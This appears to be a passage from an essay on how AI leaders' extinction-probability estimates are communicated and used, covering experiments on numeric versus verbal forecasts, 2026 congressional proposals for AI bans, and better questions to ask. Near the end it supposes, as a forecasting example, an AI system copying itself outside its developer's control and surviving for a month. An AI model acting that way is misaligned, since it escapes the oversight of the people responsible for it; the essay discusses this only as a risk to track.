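Critics worry that precise probabilities look more scientific than they are and so encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers, and on members of the public. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid on a compound in Syria to free hostages. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the compound, while others read that there was a 65 per cent chance. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported acting and waiting for more information.

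The numbers made people more cautious. Among 199 officials who considered only the hostage raid, average support for acting was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Among the other 208 officials, who considered three scenarios, the overall drop in support was only 0.1 points and could easily have been due to chance.

It isn't clear what this implies for AI. In the experiment, the risky choice was a military operation and the cautious one was to wait. A lawmaker who hears "25 per cent" might see building AI as the risky choice and support a pause. Another might see a sweeping ban as the risky choice and ask for more evidence. We can't tell from the experiment which reaction is more common, and Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser don't know why the numbers had this effect.

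In the second experiment, officials estimated probabilities for 35 statements about world affairs, either as percentages or by choosing one of seven phrases. Those who used percentages had Brier scores 14 per cent worse than those who used phrases, mainly because they gave too many answers near 0 and 100. Among the better half of participants there was no significant difference. So percentages may do more harm when officials give their own than when they read someone else's, though training seems to help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

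Estimates expressed in words can also mislead policymakers. General Gray, who was involved in the Bay of Pigs assessment that President Kennedy misread, was still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures, according to Friedman and colleagues' study of forecasting precision.

President Obama received numerical estimates before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60 per cent, while other analysts said 40. Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". If he thought the raid worth attempting at 40 per cent, he could decide without resolving the disagreement. But if he needed at least 50, his decision depended on which estimate he accepted, and he would have had to ask what each side knew that the other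 didn't.

### How US lawmakers used the leaders' statements in 2026

In Congress, the leaders' words have so far been more prominent than their numbers. In a Senate speech in early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a product that "leading experts warn could potentially wipe out all of humanity" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). That phrase could describe a risk of 0.1 per cent or 90 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted something like this in 2024, when they complained that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

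Sanders has quoted Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent at least once, according to the Kashmir Reader, but he has mostly quoted company heads for their admissions and promises. When he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres, their announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cited Musk, Hassabis and Amodei on slowing AI down. Hassabis had said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused. In an August letter published by his Senate office, Sanders reminded Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of earlier commitments, such as OpenAI's 2025 statement that it would "halt further development" if its AI reached a critical threshold without strong safeguards.

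These quoted promises are more useful to a legislator than a p(doom) because someone can check whether their conditions are met, and a company that breaks one has to explain why.

Sanders announced his best-known proposal too early for the figures of September 2026 to have inspired it. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, is dated 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon's resignation post. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. The episode gave the bill's sponsors new arguments and a larger audience. Representative Greg Casar wrote that "this is an emergency" and called for hearings, Common Dreams reported, and Sanders arranged a briefing for senators. The title of The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon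 rejects it* indicates that not everyone in government was persuaded.

In his December speech Sanders allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). This implies that the break-even probability for a ban is fairly low. Whether he is right depends on how much a ban would cost and how far it would reduce the risk, and he can't settle either by quoting Hinton. If a ban cost $100,000 per resident and halved the risk, the government in the earlier example should adopt it at any probability above 2 per cent.

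Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January.

### Could high figures make people give up?

People who hear that those building AI expect a serious chance of extinction may conclude that nothing can be done. A Fortune reporter complained that Coxon's post left the public anxious and unsure what to do. If high figures cause despair, leaders who state them could make a catastrophe more likely.

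No one seems to have tested this in an experiment, and the indirect evidence is mixed at best. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the November midterm elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. These voters had probably not given up, but many of them were worried about electricity bills, so the results don't show that fear of extinction moves people to act.

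A high figure alone doesn't justify fatalism. A safety measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth 25 times as much when the risk is 25 per cent as when it is 1 per cent. Giving up makes sense only if nothing people do would change the figure, and a single p(doom) doesn't show whether they can change it. A leader who worries about causing despair could give two figures, such as 25 per cent on the present course and 5 per cent if governments agree on strict rules. That would be more honest than lowering the first figure to keep people calm, and more useful to governments writing the rules.

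### Better questions than "what is your p(doom)?"

An interviewer or a congressional committee could get much more from a leader with a few further questions.

- **Event:** What exactly would happen, and how many people would die or lose control of their future? Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what outcomes could be similarly bad.
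- **Deadline:** By what calendar date?
- **Condition:** Does the figure assume that companies keep racing, that governments step in, or that someone builds superintelligence at all? What would it be otherwise?
- **Range:** What are the lowest and highest figures you would consider reasonable? Would you give the same answer in the form "1 in X"?
- **Reasons:** Which steps lead to the catastrophe, how likely is each, and what have you seen that outsiders haven't? What would you say if you ignored your colleagues' opinions?
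- **Signs:** What could happen in the next year or two that would change your figure, and to what?
- **Interests:** What do you own, and would you or your company gain if people believed you?
- **Record:** Will you put all this in writing, with today's date?

Only the question about signs can turn a p(doom) into something people can score while there is still time to act. Suppose a leader whose estimate is 25 per cent names a sign, such as an AI system that copies itself outside its developer's control and survives for a month before the end of 2027. The leader says that this would raise the estimate to 40 per cent, and that its absence would lower it to 20. These answers are consistent only if the leader gives the sign a 25 per cent probability, because a quarter of 40 plus three-quarters of 20 is 25. The interviewer can ask whether the leader accepts that probability. If the leader thinks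 the sign is almost certain, one of the other figures has to change.

By January 2028 everyone would know whether the sign had appeared. One result would be little evidence of the leader's calibration, but ten leaders who each named ten signs would produce a hundred forecasts, some of them independent enough to be worth scoring. Listeners could also see whether each leader changed their estimate as promised. A leader who says that a sign would raise the figure to 40 per cent, but still says 25 after it appears, should explain why to the public. Without a dated record, the leader could say that the sign had never mattered much.
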